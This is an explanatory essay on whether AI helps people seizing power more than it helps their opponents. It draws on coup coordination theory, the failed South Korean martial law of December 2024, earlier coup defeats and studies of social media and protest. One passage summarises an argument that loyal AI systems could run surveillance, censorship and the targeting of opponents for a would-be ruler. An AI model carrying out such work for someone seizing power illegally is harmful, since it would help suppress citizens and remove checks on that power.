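# Does AI also speed up resistance to a seizure of power?

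## What is counter-mobilization, and why would AI change its speed?

A seizure of power means taking or keeping control of a state by illegal means, whether soldiers, officials or a sitting leader do it. The people who carry it out, the consolidators, rarely control the whole state immediately. The consolidation period runs from their first illegal act until organized reversal is no longer practical. During that period, crowds, strikers, legislators and disobedient officials may still reverse the seizure, and their organized refusal is called counter-mobilization. AI could plausibly shorten the consolidation period or speed up counter-mobilization, and people disagree about which effect is bigger.

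*AI-enabled coups*, by the research organization Forethought, argues that AI could help those consolidating power. Today even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers to cooperate. AI systems loyal to one person could do much of that work, and inside a government they would help with surveillance, censorship and the targeting of opponents. Strikes would lose their force if AI could do the strikers' jobs. The paper considers systems that outperform top human experts in fields such as strategy and cyber offence, and it focuses more on how much power a ruler would gain than on how quickly. But a ruler who can find, silence and replace opponents sooner would also need less time to consolidate power.

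Opponents of a seizure of power can use AI too. With a language model (an AI system trained on text that can write, translate and summarize), a strike committee can put out an appeal in five languages in minutes, and encrypted messages are hard for the authorities to read. *Extreme power concentration*, an essay from the career advice group 80,000 Hours, ranks the concentration of power through AI among the world's most pressing problems. It also lists forces that work against concentration: competition between companies could keep strong models in ordinary consumers' hands, and AI might make institutions more transparent. These forces concern power in general, so the claim that resistance gets faster needs evidence from protests, shutdowns and particular tools.

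### Coups and self-coups

In a coup, soldiers or officials illegally remove the government in office. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a registry at the University of Illinois, lists 1,161 coup events between 1945 and early 2026: 472 realized coups, 408 attempts and 281 conspiracies. Excluding the conspiracies, about 54 percent succeeded, so coups often fail after they have begun.

In a self-coup, a leader already in office suspends the bodies that limit him, such as parliament or the courts. Scholars disagree about whether this counts as a coup. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook* (2015) describes "auto-coups", in which a ruling and usually elected executive subverts the constitutional order, but classifies them as events other than coups. The main difference for counter-mobilization is that a sitting leader already has the offices and the chain of command, and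 he can describe his first illegal act as an ordinary order.

Self-coups are becoming more common, according to an Asia Times article by the scholars who compiled the Colpus dataset of coups. Their example is South Korea, where President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024. Yoon sent soldiers and police to seize the National Assembly and tried to arrest politicians, lawyers, journalists and activists, according to The Political Quarterly. Martial law lasted only a few hours, and the German research institute GIGA credits pushback from institutions with stopping Yoon.

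Yoon's targets are typical of consolidators, who want to hold key sites, control communications and obtain obedience. The first two are largely a means to the third, as the political scientist Naunihal Singh explained in On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook*, a radio interview given a few days after the failed Turkish coup of July 2016. He said a parliament building has no tactical relevance, and that holding it is like taking down one side's flag and putting up another. Plotters take the main television and radio stations and shut down the rest, so that theirs is the only account of who is in charge. They can do this with few troops; Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough, where they kept other forces from intervening.

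Opponents have to produce enough visible refusal early enough for undecided people to see it before they choose a side. The most important form of refusal is defection, when soldiers, police or officials do not carry out the consolidators' orders. They can defect openly or by stalling, as when a colonel spends the night claiming he cannot find fuel for his tanks.

### Why officers join the side they expect to win

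*Seizing Power* (2014), by the political scientist Singh, draws on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. It argues against two older accounts of coups, which the historian Danny Orbach describes in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017). One treats a coup as a battle that the more capable force wins. Singh answers that both sides want to rule the country, not wreck it, so the losers usually flee or surrender once the other side gains the advantage. The other account treats a coup as a kind of election, in which officers back the side they agree with. But most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana told him their politics had little to do with their choice. Self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers led them to back whichever side looked likely to win.

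Singh therefore describes a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz names the version he uses, the "battle of the sexes", where two players want different outcomes but would both rather match than split. As an illustration, suppose each of two colonels gets 2 if both end up on the side he prefers, 1 if both end up on the other side, and 0 if they split and their men have to shoot at each other. If one colonel prefers the government and thinks the other will join the coup with probability *p*, his expected payoff is *p* from joining and 2(1 − *p*) from staying loyal. He joins once he thinks *p* is above two-thirds, even though he likes the coup no better than before.

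This is why coup broadcasts tend to contain little argument. In Orbach's summary, Singh thinks plotters should announce that they have already won and that everyone important is with them, without arguing that their cause is just. Singh calls this "making a fact", a phrase Mitchell Sutton (2016) explains in a review that shares the title of Singh's book, *Seizing Power*. A false announcement may become true an hour later if enough colonels believe it. The speaker matters too. Singh told On the Media that viewers believe a general who shows his face, since he would hardly take the risk unless he expected to succeed, whereas the Turkish plotters gave an anonymous statement to a newsreader.

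Expectations can reverse just as fast. On 20 July 1944, while nobody in Berlin was sure whether Hitler had survived the bomb, the conspirators swayed many German officers by assuring them that the whole army had joined the plot. Late in the afternoon Goebbels announced on the radio that Hitler was alive, and even supporters of the plot began to desert it. Orbach, who has written a history of the conspiracy, thinks this partly supports Singh and partly counts against him. The conspirators kept claiming universal support after the broadcast, but with Hitler alive, an army steeped in Nazi ideology did not find the claim credible. Officers' loyalties therefore limit what they can come to expect of each other.

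There are other reasons for caution. Singh's statistics use only two correlates of success, the rank of the plotters and the outcomes of past coups, and Sutton points out that a general may win because he has more force, not because people find him more credible. Seven of the eight case studies come from Ghana. In one of them, the 1967 attempt, The Strategy Bridge notes that loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters, so loyalty seems to have mattered more than messaging. Singh also concludes that street protest is unlikely to stop a coup, but Orbach objects, citing Turkey, where angry crowds surrounded the tanks. Expectations about who will win probably don't fully explain any coup, but they do seem to explain a large part of most, and crowds can affect the outcome by changing what officers expect.

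Information alone does not settle those expectations. If each colonel learns privately that the coup is faltering, he still has to wonder whether the others have heard, and whether they know that he has. To act together at a risk, people need common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a thing, knows that the others know it, and so on. Singh took much of this part of his argument from Michael Chwe's work, according to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. A national broadcast creates common knowledge because every viewer knows that the rest of the country is watching. In 2016, Singh was less sure about social media. He said Twitter spreads information very well, "but it spreads it privately". A language model that wrote a different appeal for each of a million recipients would have the same weakness, perhaps in a worse form, since no two recipients would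 have read the same thing.

### Opposition that nobody can see

Civilians face a version of the colonels' problem. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) coined the term preference falsification for publicly expressing a political preference that differs from one's private preference. In his model, each person weighs the rewards and punishments for a public stance, which depend on how much support that stance already has, against the discomfort of pretending. People leave out their own effect on the outcome because it is too small to matter. So the larger someone expects the opposition to be, the less they have to dislike the government before they will say so publicly.

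When many people hide their dislike of a government, it looks popular, but its support can collapse if the opposition appears to grow even slightly. Kuran's best example is Iran, where a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure in September 1977, sixteen months before the monarchy ended. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini was declaring in public that the monarchy was about to collapse, but he told close associates that the Shah would survive. Kuran applied the idea to the 1989 uprisings in Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never*, where he argued that people who hid their antipathy had misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising.

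The theory explains surprises better than it predicts them, because the preferences that drive it stay hidden until people reveal them. Kuran also sets aside coups without popular participation, so applying his account to the days after a seizure of power stretches it somewhat. Two details still carry over well. In his model, some people count more than others, so a lieutenant stationed in the capital has more weight than a peasant in a remote region. He also suggests that new revolutionary rulers repress early because they remember how quickly support for their predecessors crumbled.

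### A crowd of one hundred

The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this kind of dependence mathematically in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the share of a group that he would have to see join before he joined. Granovetter's running example is a riot, but he meant the model to apply to strikes and votes as well.

In an example from Granovetter, 100 people stand in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must riot before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by a second person with threshold 2, the riot stops at one person, because everyone else is waiting for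 at least two. This change moves the average threshold only from 49.50 to 49.51, and a poll would not detect the difference. Yet Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens looking on at a troublemaker.

Information can have the same effect as that one replacement. If a wall hides the instigator in the first crowd from the person with threshold 1, nobody else will act on the strength of a single rioter, so a riot that would have drawn in everyone stops at one person. If a rumour spreads through the second crowd that two people have acted when only one has, both people with threshold 2 join, which makes three, then the person with threshold 3 follows, and so on until all 100 are rioting. In both cases people are as angry as before, but their beliefs about what others are doing have changed. In the second case the belief was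 false when it spread, as a coup broadcast may be.

The example is built to be sensitive to small changes. If ten people had each threshold, one replacement or one wall would make little difference. But Granovetter shows that the sensitivity does not depend on evenly spaced thresholds. When the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with an average of 25, the riot stops at six people or fewer if the standard deviation is below about 12.2, and takes in nearly everyone if it is just above that. He also considers crowds of 100 formed at random from a city where the thresholds 0 to 99 are equally common. In just over half of these crowds, at most one person riots, because by chance nobody has threshold 0 or nobody has threshold 1.

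His simple model assumes that everyone can see everyone else, which he says is often inappropriate, and it doesn't account for participants being removed. Both simplifications matter in a seizure of power, because consolidators stop people from seeing each other and arrest participants. Arresting the person with threshold 1 has the same effect as the wall, so a list of the few people most ready to act first would be very useful to them.

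The model also predicts where the crowd ends up, but not how long that takes. If *r*(*t*) is the share that has joined after *t* rounds and *F*(*x*) is the share of people with a threshold of *x* or less, then *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)). For the first crowd, this adds one person per round. A round is the time people need to notice that someone new has joined and to act on it. If a round takes ten minutes, the hundredth person joins after nearly seventeen hours. If it takes one minute, the hundredth person joins after an hour and forty minutes. If the consolidators need twelve hours to secure the capital, the same crowd with the same grievances loses in the first case and wins in the second. The numbers are invented, but they show how a tool that only helps people notice and act faster could decide the outcome.

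Speed may also affect how many people try to seize power. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a study of coups and self-coups, uses a statistical model that links the number of coup attempts to their expected chance of success, so a lasting advantage for consolidators would probably bring more attempts as well as more successes. All of this assumes that consolidators need people to obey them, which armies of automated weapons might one day change. As long as they need that obedience, the effect of AI on a seizure of power depends on how long consolidators take to look like certain winners, how long their opponents take to make refusal visible, and which steps AI can shorten for each side.

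## How have coups been defeated in their first hours?

South Korea's failed self-coup of December 2024 is a good case for timing these steps, because parliament, courts and journalists have since reconstructed most of the night. President Yoon held office for months afterwards, but the contest over martial law lasted about two and a half hours.

### The night of 3 December

At 22:27 Yoon announced martial law in a live televised address. The Constitutional Court later found that his defence minister had told the head of military counterintelligence to locate 14 people for possible arrest, including the speaker of parliament and several party leaders (verdict translated in Korea Pro's *Full text*, 2025). Police closed the gates of the parliament, the National Assembly, at 22:50, according to its secretary general at a press conference reported by The Korea Times (2024).

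South Korea's constitution allows a majority of the Assembly, 151 of 300 members, to end martial law, so lawmakers set off for parliament as soon as they heard it had been declared. Lee Jae-myung, the opposition leader, streamed his journey live from his phone for nearly 23 minutes, according to *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance*, an Associated Press reconstruction (Rising and Kim, 2024). From the car, he warned that soldiers would probably come to arrest members and asked citizens to come and help lawmakers get in. Near the end, the footage shows him climbing a fence into the grounds.

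At 23:28 the military announced a decree that banned political activity, including the Assembly's, and put the media under military control. It took no immediate steps to enforce the decree. Reuters' *South Korea's short-lived martial law* reports that helicopters began landing behind the Assembly building at about 23:40, while the secretary general put the first arrival at 23:48. The helicopters brought in around 230 soldiers over the next hour and a half, and about 50 more climbed the wall at 00:40.

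By about midnight more than 150 lawmakers had reached parliament, but many who arrived after the soldiers and police struggled to reach the main chamber. Staff and citizens barricaded the entrances. At about 00:36 soldiers broke windows and entered the building. The 67-year-old speaker, Woo Won-shik, who had also climbed a fence, opened the session at 00:48. Meanwhile, Yoon ordered the army's special warfare commander to break down the doors and drag people out, because the lawmakers did not yet have a quorum.

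At 01:02 the Assembly voted 190 to 0 to lift martial law, and within minutes the soldiers began to leave. Yoon waited more than three hours before saying on television that he would comply. His cabinet formally lifted martial law at about 04:30, six hours after the declaration, and nobody had died.

### Why the vote came in time

Yoon's own broadcast alerted his opponents more than an hour before the first helicopter landed. Singh thinks plotters should announce that they have already won, but Yoon's announcement made the seizure common knowledge while he was still carrying it out.

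People then learned by phone where to go. Yuting Alina He's *How livestreaming helped save South Korean democracy* credits Lee's stream with mobilizing the public and notes that it drew more than 2.75 million views on YouTube. Her evidence, the view count and the comments beneath the video, doesn't show how many people watched before midnight or how many of those who came would have stayed home without the stream. Song Hwa, 35, told CNN that she rushed to the Assembly with her husband after hearing Yoon's declaration. The stream probably mattered, because it was public and viewers could see Lee taking the risk he asked others to take. But television, ordinary phone calls and Yoon himself were spreading the same news.

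All of this depended on those seizing power leaving the networks alone. When South Korea's main web portal, Naver, faltered that night, people feared censorship, but the company blamed heavy traffic, and the science ministry said it had received no requests related to martial law. Prosecutors say Yoon ordered his interior minister to cut power and water to news organizations critical of him. The minister sought the fire service's help, but it took no action. South Koreans could organize by phone partly because Yoon's plan for silencing the media relied on officials who didn't carry it out.

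In Seoul, the law saved opponents of the coup more time than any message could have. People resisting a coup usually have to work out, while afraid, where to gather, what to demand and what would count as winning. The constitution had already settled that they should gather at the Assembly and demand a vote, which needed 151 members to pass. Prospect's *How ordinary people stopped a coup in South Korea* (2025) traces these rules to the country's transition to democracy in 1987. The vote also gave soldiers a lawful reason to go home, so a commander could withdraw without declaring himself a rebel.

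Geography helped too. The Assembly stands on Yeouido, an island in the Han River in the middle of Seoul, and roughly half of all South Koreans live in the capital region. Many lawmakers and thousands of potential protesters were a taxi ride away, while the helicopters had to come from a province to the south. Some taxi drivers took people to the Assembly for free.

Many of those who came were thinking of 1980, when soldiers of the same Special Warfare Command killed hundreds of people in the city of Gwangju during protests against martial law. Prospect's interviews suggest that this memory, which could have kept people at home, led some to come. A 39-year-old musician who rarely attended rallies reasoned that few others would turn out so late on a work night and decided it was his turn. Unlike the people in Granovetter's square, he went because he expected others to stay away, and enough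 people like him can start a crowd without anyone to copy. But journalists interviewed people who went, and those whom the memory frightened into staying home are harder to find.

### The soldiers who took their time

Yoon's soldiers could still have succeeded if they had moved faster. Their helicopters needed permission to enter Seoul's airspace, and Colonel Kim Moon-sang, the officer responsible, refused three times, first at 22:46, because the crews would not say clearly why they were coming. I-CONnect's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* puts the resulting delay at 40 minutes. The newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun reports a wait of 12 minutes, from a holding order at about 22:59 to clearance at about 23:11. If the times given for the first refusal and the clearance are both right, they were 25 minutes apart.

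Even 12 more minutes could have mattered. The soldiers broke into the building 26 minutes before the vote, so breaking in 12 minutes earlier would have given them 38 minutes to reach the chamber. If they had broken in 40 minutes earlier, they would have been inside just before midnight, while members were still arriving. Once 190 members were in the chamber, soldiers would have had to remove 40 of them in front of live cameras to prevent a majority.

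The flight was only one of the delays. The first soldiers to land took most of an hour to get into the building, because people stood in their way and the soldiers did not use the force they had. Another officer told his troops not to cross the Seogang Bridge to Yeouido and to wait for instructions. Soldiers sent to search the National Election Commission drove slowly, and some stopped to eat instant noodles.

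The arrests failed in a similar way. Military counterintelligence did not know where its 14 targets were, so its commander asked the national police chief and the deputy director of the intelligence service to help find them. The deputy director testified that he refused. The police chief testified that he ignored the request because tracking people's locations was illegal and arrests required warrants. The plan needed the cooperation of people outside the small group that had made it, and each of them could withhold it.

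Some police and soldiers obeyed Yoon. The Constitutional Court found that he telephoned the police chief six times, that the police then sealed off the Assembly completely, and that some lawmakers never got in. GIGA stresses that significant parts of the deployed units obeyed and that troops took control of the election commission's buildings. It thinks a less amateurish attempt might have succeeded, since Yoon had put loyal officers in key commands.

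In the court's view, the Assembly could vote so quickly only because the public resisted and the soldiers and police carried out their orders passively. The judges said this to reject the argument that the quick ending made Yoon's offence less serious, so they did not need to determine how much each cause contributed. *South Korea's Impeachment Tests* (Kwak, 2025) lists the citizens, the hesitant troops, the determined lawmakers and the votes from Yoon's own party as joint causes. Nobody can separate the effects of these causes by studying a single night. A crowd gives a soldier who already doubts his orders a reason to wait, and his waiting makes it safer for more people to join the crowd.

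### What the courts have decided since

The Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025. On 19 February 2026 a district court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection. The presiding judge found that he had intended to paralyze the Assembly for a considerable time (Regan, Seo and Bae, *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol handed life sentence*, CNN, 2026). Yoon appealed, arguing that he had only meant to warn the opposition. The prosecution is again asking for the death penalty, and the Seoul High Court will rule on 26 January 2027 (*Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case*, The Korea Times, 2026).

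In July 2026 South Korea's Supreme Court upheld former president Yoon's seven-year prison sentence, making it final. He was convicted of violating cabinet members' right to deliberate, falsifying the martial law proclamation and using his security service to resist arrest (Los Angeles Times, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026). In a separate case, prosecutors accused him of sending drones over Pyongyang to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. On 4 December 2026 an appeals court cut his sentence in that case from 30 years to 23 (Xinhua, *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years*, 2026).

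The Supreme Court has also called the declaration itself unconstitutional and illegal. Anews' *South Korea's top court overturns ex-Premier Han's 15-year prison sentence* (2026) reports that the court did so in November 2026, in the case of former prime minister Han Duck-soo. But the court sent his case back to the appeals court because it doubted that the evidence proved he had intended to undermine the constitution.

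### Four earlier defeats

Opponents defeated coups quickly long before phones could livestream. The times below run from the first open move to the attempt's visible collapse, and all except Seoul's are approximate.

| Case | Time to collapse | Main channels for the call to resist | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algiers, April 1961 | 4 days | Radio, heard on transistor sets | At least 1 |
| Moscow, August 1991 | 2½ days | Leaflets, faxes, foreign radio, one television report | 3 |
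| Burkina Faso, September 2015 | 7 days | Clandestine radio, phones, trade unions | More than 10 |
| Turkey, July 2016 | 9 hours, to the surrender on the Istanbul bridge | Video call shown on television, text messages, mosque loudspeakers | About 250, not counting plotters |
| Seoul, December 2024 | 6 hours | Television, livestreams | None |

Four retired French generals and the paratroopers who followed them seized Algiers on the night of 21–22 April 1961 to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up French rule in Algeria. De Gaulle spoke on television and radio on the evening of 23 April, more than 40 hours later, and forbade soldiers to carry out the generals' orders. Many conscripts owned transistor radios, so they heard him in their barracks at the same time as their officers. Officers who favoured the coup could no longer keep such news from their men, and each man knew that the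 rest of the barracks had heard it too. Many conscripts then refused to cooperate, and the coup collapsed over the next two days.

The Soviet hardliners who announced their takeover on 19 August 1991 controlled state television but failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic. By early afternoon he was standing on a tank outside his parliament building, reading out an appeal against them. People spread it by leaflet and fax, and foreign radio stations repeated it. That evening a state television report showed him on the tank, so viewers learned of the resistance even from a channel the hardliners controlled. Tens of thousands of people gathered around the building. Three young men died on the second night. The planned assault on the building never came, largely because the commanders who would have led it did not want to.

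In Burkina Faso, the presidential guard detained the interim president and prime minister on 16 September 2015. Protesters came out almost immediately, the speaker of the interim parliament used a clandestine radio station to call for resistance, and the unions declared a strike. The guard fired on crowds in the capital, Ouagadougou, and kept control of the city for several days. The attempt collapsed after units of the regular army drove in from the provinces and confronted the guard. The interim president returned to office on 23 September. Protest made it harder for the army to accept the coup, but the guard gave way to soldiers who were at least as well armed.

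Turkey's plotters closed the Istanbul bridges at about 22:00 on 15 July 2016. Within about an hour, the prime minister was on air describing an illegal attempt by part of the military. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appeared shortly before 00:30, when a television presenter held her phone up to the studio camera during a video call with him. He asked people to go to the squares and airports. Text messages and mosque loudspeakers repeated the call, and large crowds went out and confronted the soldiers, many of whom surrendered by morning. The phone let him speak from wherever he was, and television made his appeal common knowledge. The crowds did not defeat the coup alone, because police and loyal army units also fought the plotters. The death toll shows how dangerous it can be to call unarmed people towards soldiers who are willing to shoot.

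### Myanmar, where speed was not enough

Myanmar's army seized power in the early hours of 1 February 2021, just before a newly elected parliament was due to meet, and detained the civilian leader Aung San Suu Kyi and the president. Resistance came fast, and hospital staff began to strike on the third day. By the first weekend tens of thousands of people marched in Yangon, the largest city, and on 22 February a general strike closed businesses across the country. Civil servants, bank workers and railway staff stayed away from work for weeks. People organized much of this by phone even though the army repeatedly cut mobile data.

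The junta stayed in power. Soldiers and police fired on the crowds, at first occasionally and then systematically, and on 27 March they killed more than a hundred people. Some police and soldiers deserted individually, but no large unit changed sides. By then many opponents had concluded that peaceful protest could not win, and the conflict turned into a civil war that has killed thousands.

Several of the things that helped in Seoul were missing in Myanmar in 2021. The army detained the country's leaders before it announced anything, so legislators had no chance to race to parliament as they did in Seoul after the televised declaration. Parliament could not have lawfully voted to end the emergency, because the army-written constitution gave military officers a quarter of the seats and put the armed forces beyond civilian control. The soldiers had also spent years fighting inside the country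 and lived largely apart from the people they were now facing. If the crowds of the first weekend had come out on the first evening, they might have caught some commanders undecided, but it seems unlikely that this would have been enough, because the commanders stayed united through much larger protests three weeks later.

### Larger sets of cases

Six cases chosen because they are famous can't show how often resistance works. Stephen Zunes, a political scientist, compared eight coups that were defeated with four that succeeded, and Aslan and Özkan assembled 19 cases of civilian resistance to coups. These collections show that the defeats of the coups in Moscow and Seoul were not isolated cases, but they are weaker evidence of how much civilians contribute to defeating a coup.

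Both collections have a selection problem. A set of cases of civilian resistance leaves out the coups that nobody resisted, including those where soldiers frightened people off the streets on the first morning, so it cannot show how the same coups would have gone without resistance. Zunes does include coups that succeeded, which is an improvement, but the ratio of eight defeats in twelve cases still comes from the choice of cases. A researcher who picks cases to contrast defeat with success can end up with almost any ratio. The gap of some 20 percentage points between this ratio and the Cline Center's registry, where about 46 percent of coups that got under way failed, therefore doesn't measure how much resistance raises the failure rate.

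Cause and effect are also hard to separate. If people join a protest once they think the coup is failing, large crowds will accompany defeated coups even where the crowds changed nothing. A divided army produces the same pattern, because division makes a coup more likely to fail and protest safer. A better test would start from all 880 realized and attempted coups in the registry, record how strong the plotters looked at the start, and note whether anyone called for resistance on the first day. Even then, comparing transistor radios with livestreams would be difficult, because each would have only a handful of cases.

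### What set the pace

Spreading the news was not the slowest step in any of these cases. In Seoul the news arrived instantly, but lawmakers needed time to travel and to get 151 members into the chamber. They had that time because the soldiers were slow. After the vote, how much longer martial law lasted depended on Yoon.

In Algiers and Istanbul, people were waiting for someone they trusted to call for resistance, and being sure the call was genuine mattered as much as hearing it quickly. De Gaulle took almost two days to make his call, and Erdoğan took about two and a half hours. Each call then reached nearly everyone within minutes, and soldiers or crowds began acting on it the same night.

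In Moscow, a trusted appeal went out by the first afternoon and a crowd had gathered by the first night. Commanders spent the remaining time deciding whether to attack. Crowds also gathered early in Burkina Faso, but the regular army took days to decide to intervene and drive to the capital. In Myanmar, large crowds gathered within a week, but the soldiers sided with the coup. A faster appeal would have helped most in Algiers, where it could have saved a day or more, and least in Myanmar, where people already knew about the coup and had filled the streets.

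## Do faster protests win more often?

Hopes that AI will speed up resistance build on older hopes that phones and social networks would bring people onto the streets sooner and in greater numbers, and that movements which gather this way would succeed. Economists have found fairly good evidence that digital tools bring more people out. The evidence about success is much thinner, and at first sight it suggests the opposite.

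### VK and the Russian protests of 2011

People who join social networks may also be more or less inclined to protest, so comparing cities with many and few social media users can't by itself show whether social media affects protest. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) avoids this problem by using the way VK, Russia's dominant social network, first spread. Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University, and its first users were mostly students who had studied there with him. Their friends and relatives at home also joined early. As a result, cities that happened to send more students to the university in Durov's years had more VK users in 2011, while sending more students a few years earlier or later had no such effect.

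In December 2011, fraud in a parliamentary election set off protests in many Russian cities. A study of 625 cities estimated that 10 percent more users of the social network VK raised the probability of a protest on the first weekend after the election by 4.6 percentage points, and the number of protesters by 19 percent. But only about 0.4 percent of residents took part in cities that had protests, and 1,000 extra VK users in an average city meant about 50 extra protesters.

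VK seems to have helped people who were already unhappy to organize protests, rather than turning people against the government. If anything, cities with more users gave pro-government candidates more votes. VK's effect on protests was stronger in large cities, where organizing is harder. In those cities, protests were also smaller where users were split between VK and Facebook, although people discussed the fraud on both. VK made a difference only where its users passed roughly a quarter of the population, which fits Granovetter's idea of thresholds.

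Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023), in *Online Corrigendum to "Social Media and Protest Participation"*, report that they had used wrong coordinates for 58 of the cities, which distorted two of their control variables, the distances to Moscow and Saint Petersburg. With the correct distances, the link between Durov's fellow students and VK use almost vanishes. The F-statistic, which measures the strength of that link, drops from about 11 to 0.7, and researchers usually want at least 10. Enikolopov and his coauthors attribute the drop to the almost perfect correlation between the two corrected distances. They prefer to use driving distances, which give estimates of 4.3 percentage points and 18 percent. The 95 percent ranges are wide, at roughly 1.6 to 11.6 points and 1 to 50 percent.

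This explanation is not entirely convincing. When two control variables nearly duplicate each other, their estimates usually become imprecise and the other estimates barely move. Here the estimates for the distances were precise, and the estimate for Durov's fellow students shrank. The two distances together may therefore capture something real about which cities took up VK. Still, cities that sent more students in Durov's years had more protests whichever distances the analysis included. VK probably brought more people out to protest, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

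The Russian government was also unprepared in 2011. In *Social media and protest participation*, a later summary of their work, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023) warn that a government aware of the effect could counter it by censoring or manipulating what people see online. People planning to seize power can choose the moment and prepare for a reaction, so they may be harder to surprise.

### Phone coverage in Africa

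Manacorda and Tesei (2020), in *Liberation Technology*, studied a simpler tool, basic mobile phones, over a much larger area. They combined maps of phone coverage across Africa from 1998 to 2012 with records of where protests took place, and compared small areas within the same country. Phone companies might have expanded first into places that were already likely to protest, so they also used differences in lightning, because storms damage phone equipment and areas with more lightning got coverage more slowly. Lightning had no relation to protests before phones were available.

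*Liberation Technology*, a research summary in Microeconomic Insights, reports that phones increased protest only during economic downturns. When growth fell by about four percentage points, protests per person rose by 8 to 23 percent more in an area with full coverage than in one with none. The effect was larger in cities, in nondemocratic countries and where the state controlled the traditional media. About half of the effect came from people learning more about the economy, and half from people responding more to what their neighbours did.

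The protest records came from news reports, and journalists may hear about more protests where people have phones. But the Afrobarometer, a survey that asks Africans whether they have taken part in protests, shows much the same pattern. A more important limit here is that the study mostly covers calls and text messages, before mobile internet became common.

These two studies show that communication tools can enlarge protests when people already have a grievance, and a seizure of power would give many people one. Neither study measured how quickly a crowd formed. The Russian study comes closest, since it counted protests on the first weekend after the election. Those protests did not get the election overturned, and Vladimir Putin won the presidency three months later.

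### What a quick crowd has not built

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci offered an explanation for such disappointments in her book *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017). Before digital tools, a huge march took months to prepare. The organizers of the 1963 March on Washington had to arrange buses, food, marshals and a sound system, and settle disputes over tactics among the groups involved. That work also built trust among them and ways of making decisions together, which Tufekci calls "network internalities". A movement that organizes through social media can draw as many people without building either.

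The difference shows up after the crowd has gathered, when the government can wait, offer talks or make a partial concession, and the movement has to decide who speaks for it and whether to accept. In Tufekci's account, movements without a way to make such decisions tend to repeat the tactic that first brought them together, which she calls a "tactical freeze". During the 2013 protests at Istanbul's Gezi Park, the government chose whom to meet, and the protesters had no agreed way to respond to its offers. Politicians could take a large march in 1963 as a sign that its organizers could also run a boycott or turn out voters, but they can infer less from a march of the same size today.

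Tufekci based this on interviews, observation and comparisons between movements, so it plausibly explains how quick movements fail but doesn't measure how often they do. Hong Kong's 2019 protesters were an exception, as they kept changing tactics without formal leaders, partly by voting online. A movement may also lack organization because its government has spent years breaking up unions and parties, rather than because of social media.

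### The falling success rate

The best-known figures on how often movements win come from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who began collecting them with Maria Stephan. Epicenter's *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance* describes their original dataset of 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government or liberate a territory. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded far more often than violent ones. From 1940 to 2010, nonviolent campaigns won more than half the time on average, according to Waging Nonviolence (2017).

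The success rate has since fallen sharply. Sojourners' *Why Today's Protests Are Easier to Start…and Less Successful* gives Chenoweth's figures as about 70 percent in the 1990s and about 30 percent from 2010 to 2017. The Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab*, a page about Chenoweth's research group at Harvard, reports that mass movements demanding democracy have lost about 90 percent of the time since 2010. This doesn't contradict the other figures because it covers only one kind of movement.

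Chenoweth's explanation is partly that campaigns have become smaller. Peace Magazine reports that the average nonviolent campaign involved about 2 percent of the population in the 1980s and about 1.3 percent since 2010. Chenoweth also thinks that recent movements rely too much on marches and too little on strikes and other refusals to cooperate, which hurt a government more. Movements that organize online can reach the streets before they have a strategy, and violence at the fringes can put off potential supporters. Much of this agrees with Tufekci.

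Chenoweth rejects the alternative explanation that governments have become more brutal, because mass killings of nonviolent protesters have become less frequent in recent years. But Peace Science Digest reports that 92 percent of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 have faced some lethal violence, compared with 80 percent between 1900 and 2006. Governments may have learned to combine smaller amounts of violence with surveillance and censorship. Chenoweth also writes that the steep rise in nonviolent uprisings began before the internet, and that many skeptics think the internet helps governments watch and trap activists as easily as it helps activists organize.

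Violent campaigns have also done worse. Only 8 percent have succeeded since 2010, compared with less than 34 percent of nonviolent ones. Whatever has made governments harder to defeat seems to affect armed groups too, so how protesters use social media can't be the whole explanation.

The change may also come partly from which movements get started. In an invented example, 100 movements form in a decade without phones, and 50 of them win. Phones raise these movements' chances to 55 percent and allow another 100 weaker movements to form, each with a 20 percent chance. Now 75 of 200 movements win. The success rate has fallen from 50 to 37.5 percent, even though phones helped every movement and there are 25 more victories. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, which counts 325 nonviolent campaigns and 303 armed ones, did find more nonviolent campaigns in 2010–2019 than in any earlier decade.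 Extra, weaker movements would also pull down the average size. Nobody can test this properly without knowing which movements would have formed without the tools, and nobody knows that.

### Nepal, September 2025

Nepal is the clearest recent case of a quick, loosely organized movement that won. On 4 September 2025 the government ordered internet providers to block 26 social media platforms, including Facebook, WhatsApp and YouTube, because they had not registered with the authorities. Young Nepalis were already angry about corruption and had been sharing videos of politicians' children showing off expensive clothes and holidays. They kept organizing on TikTok, which had registered, and used software to get around the blocks.

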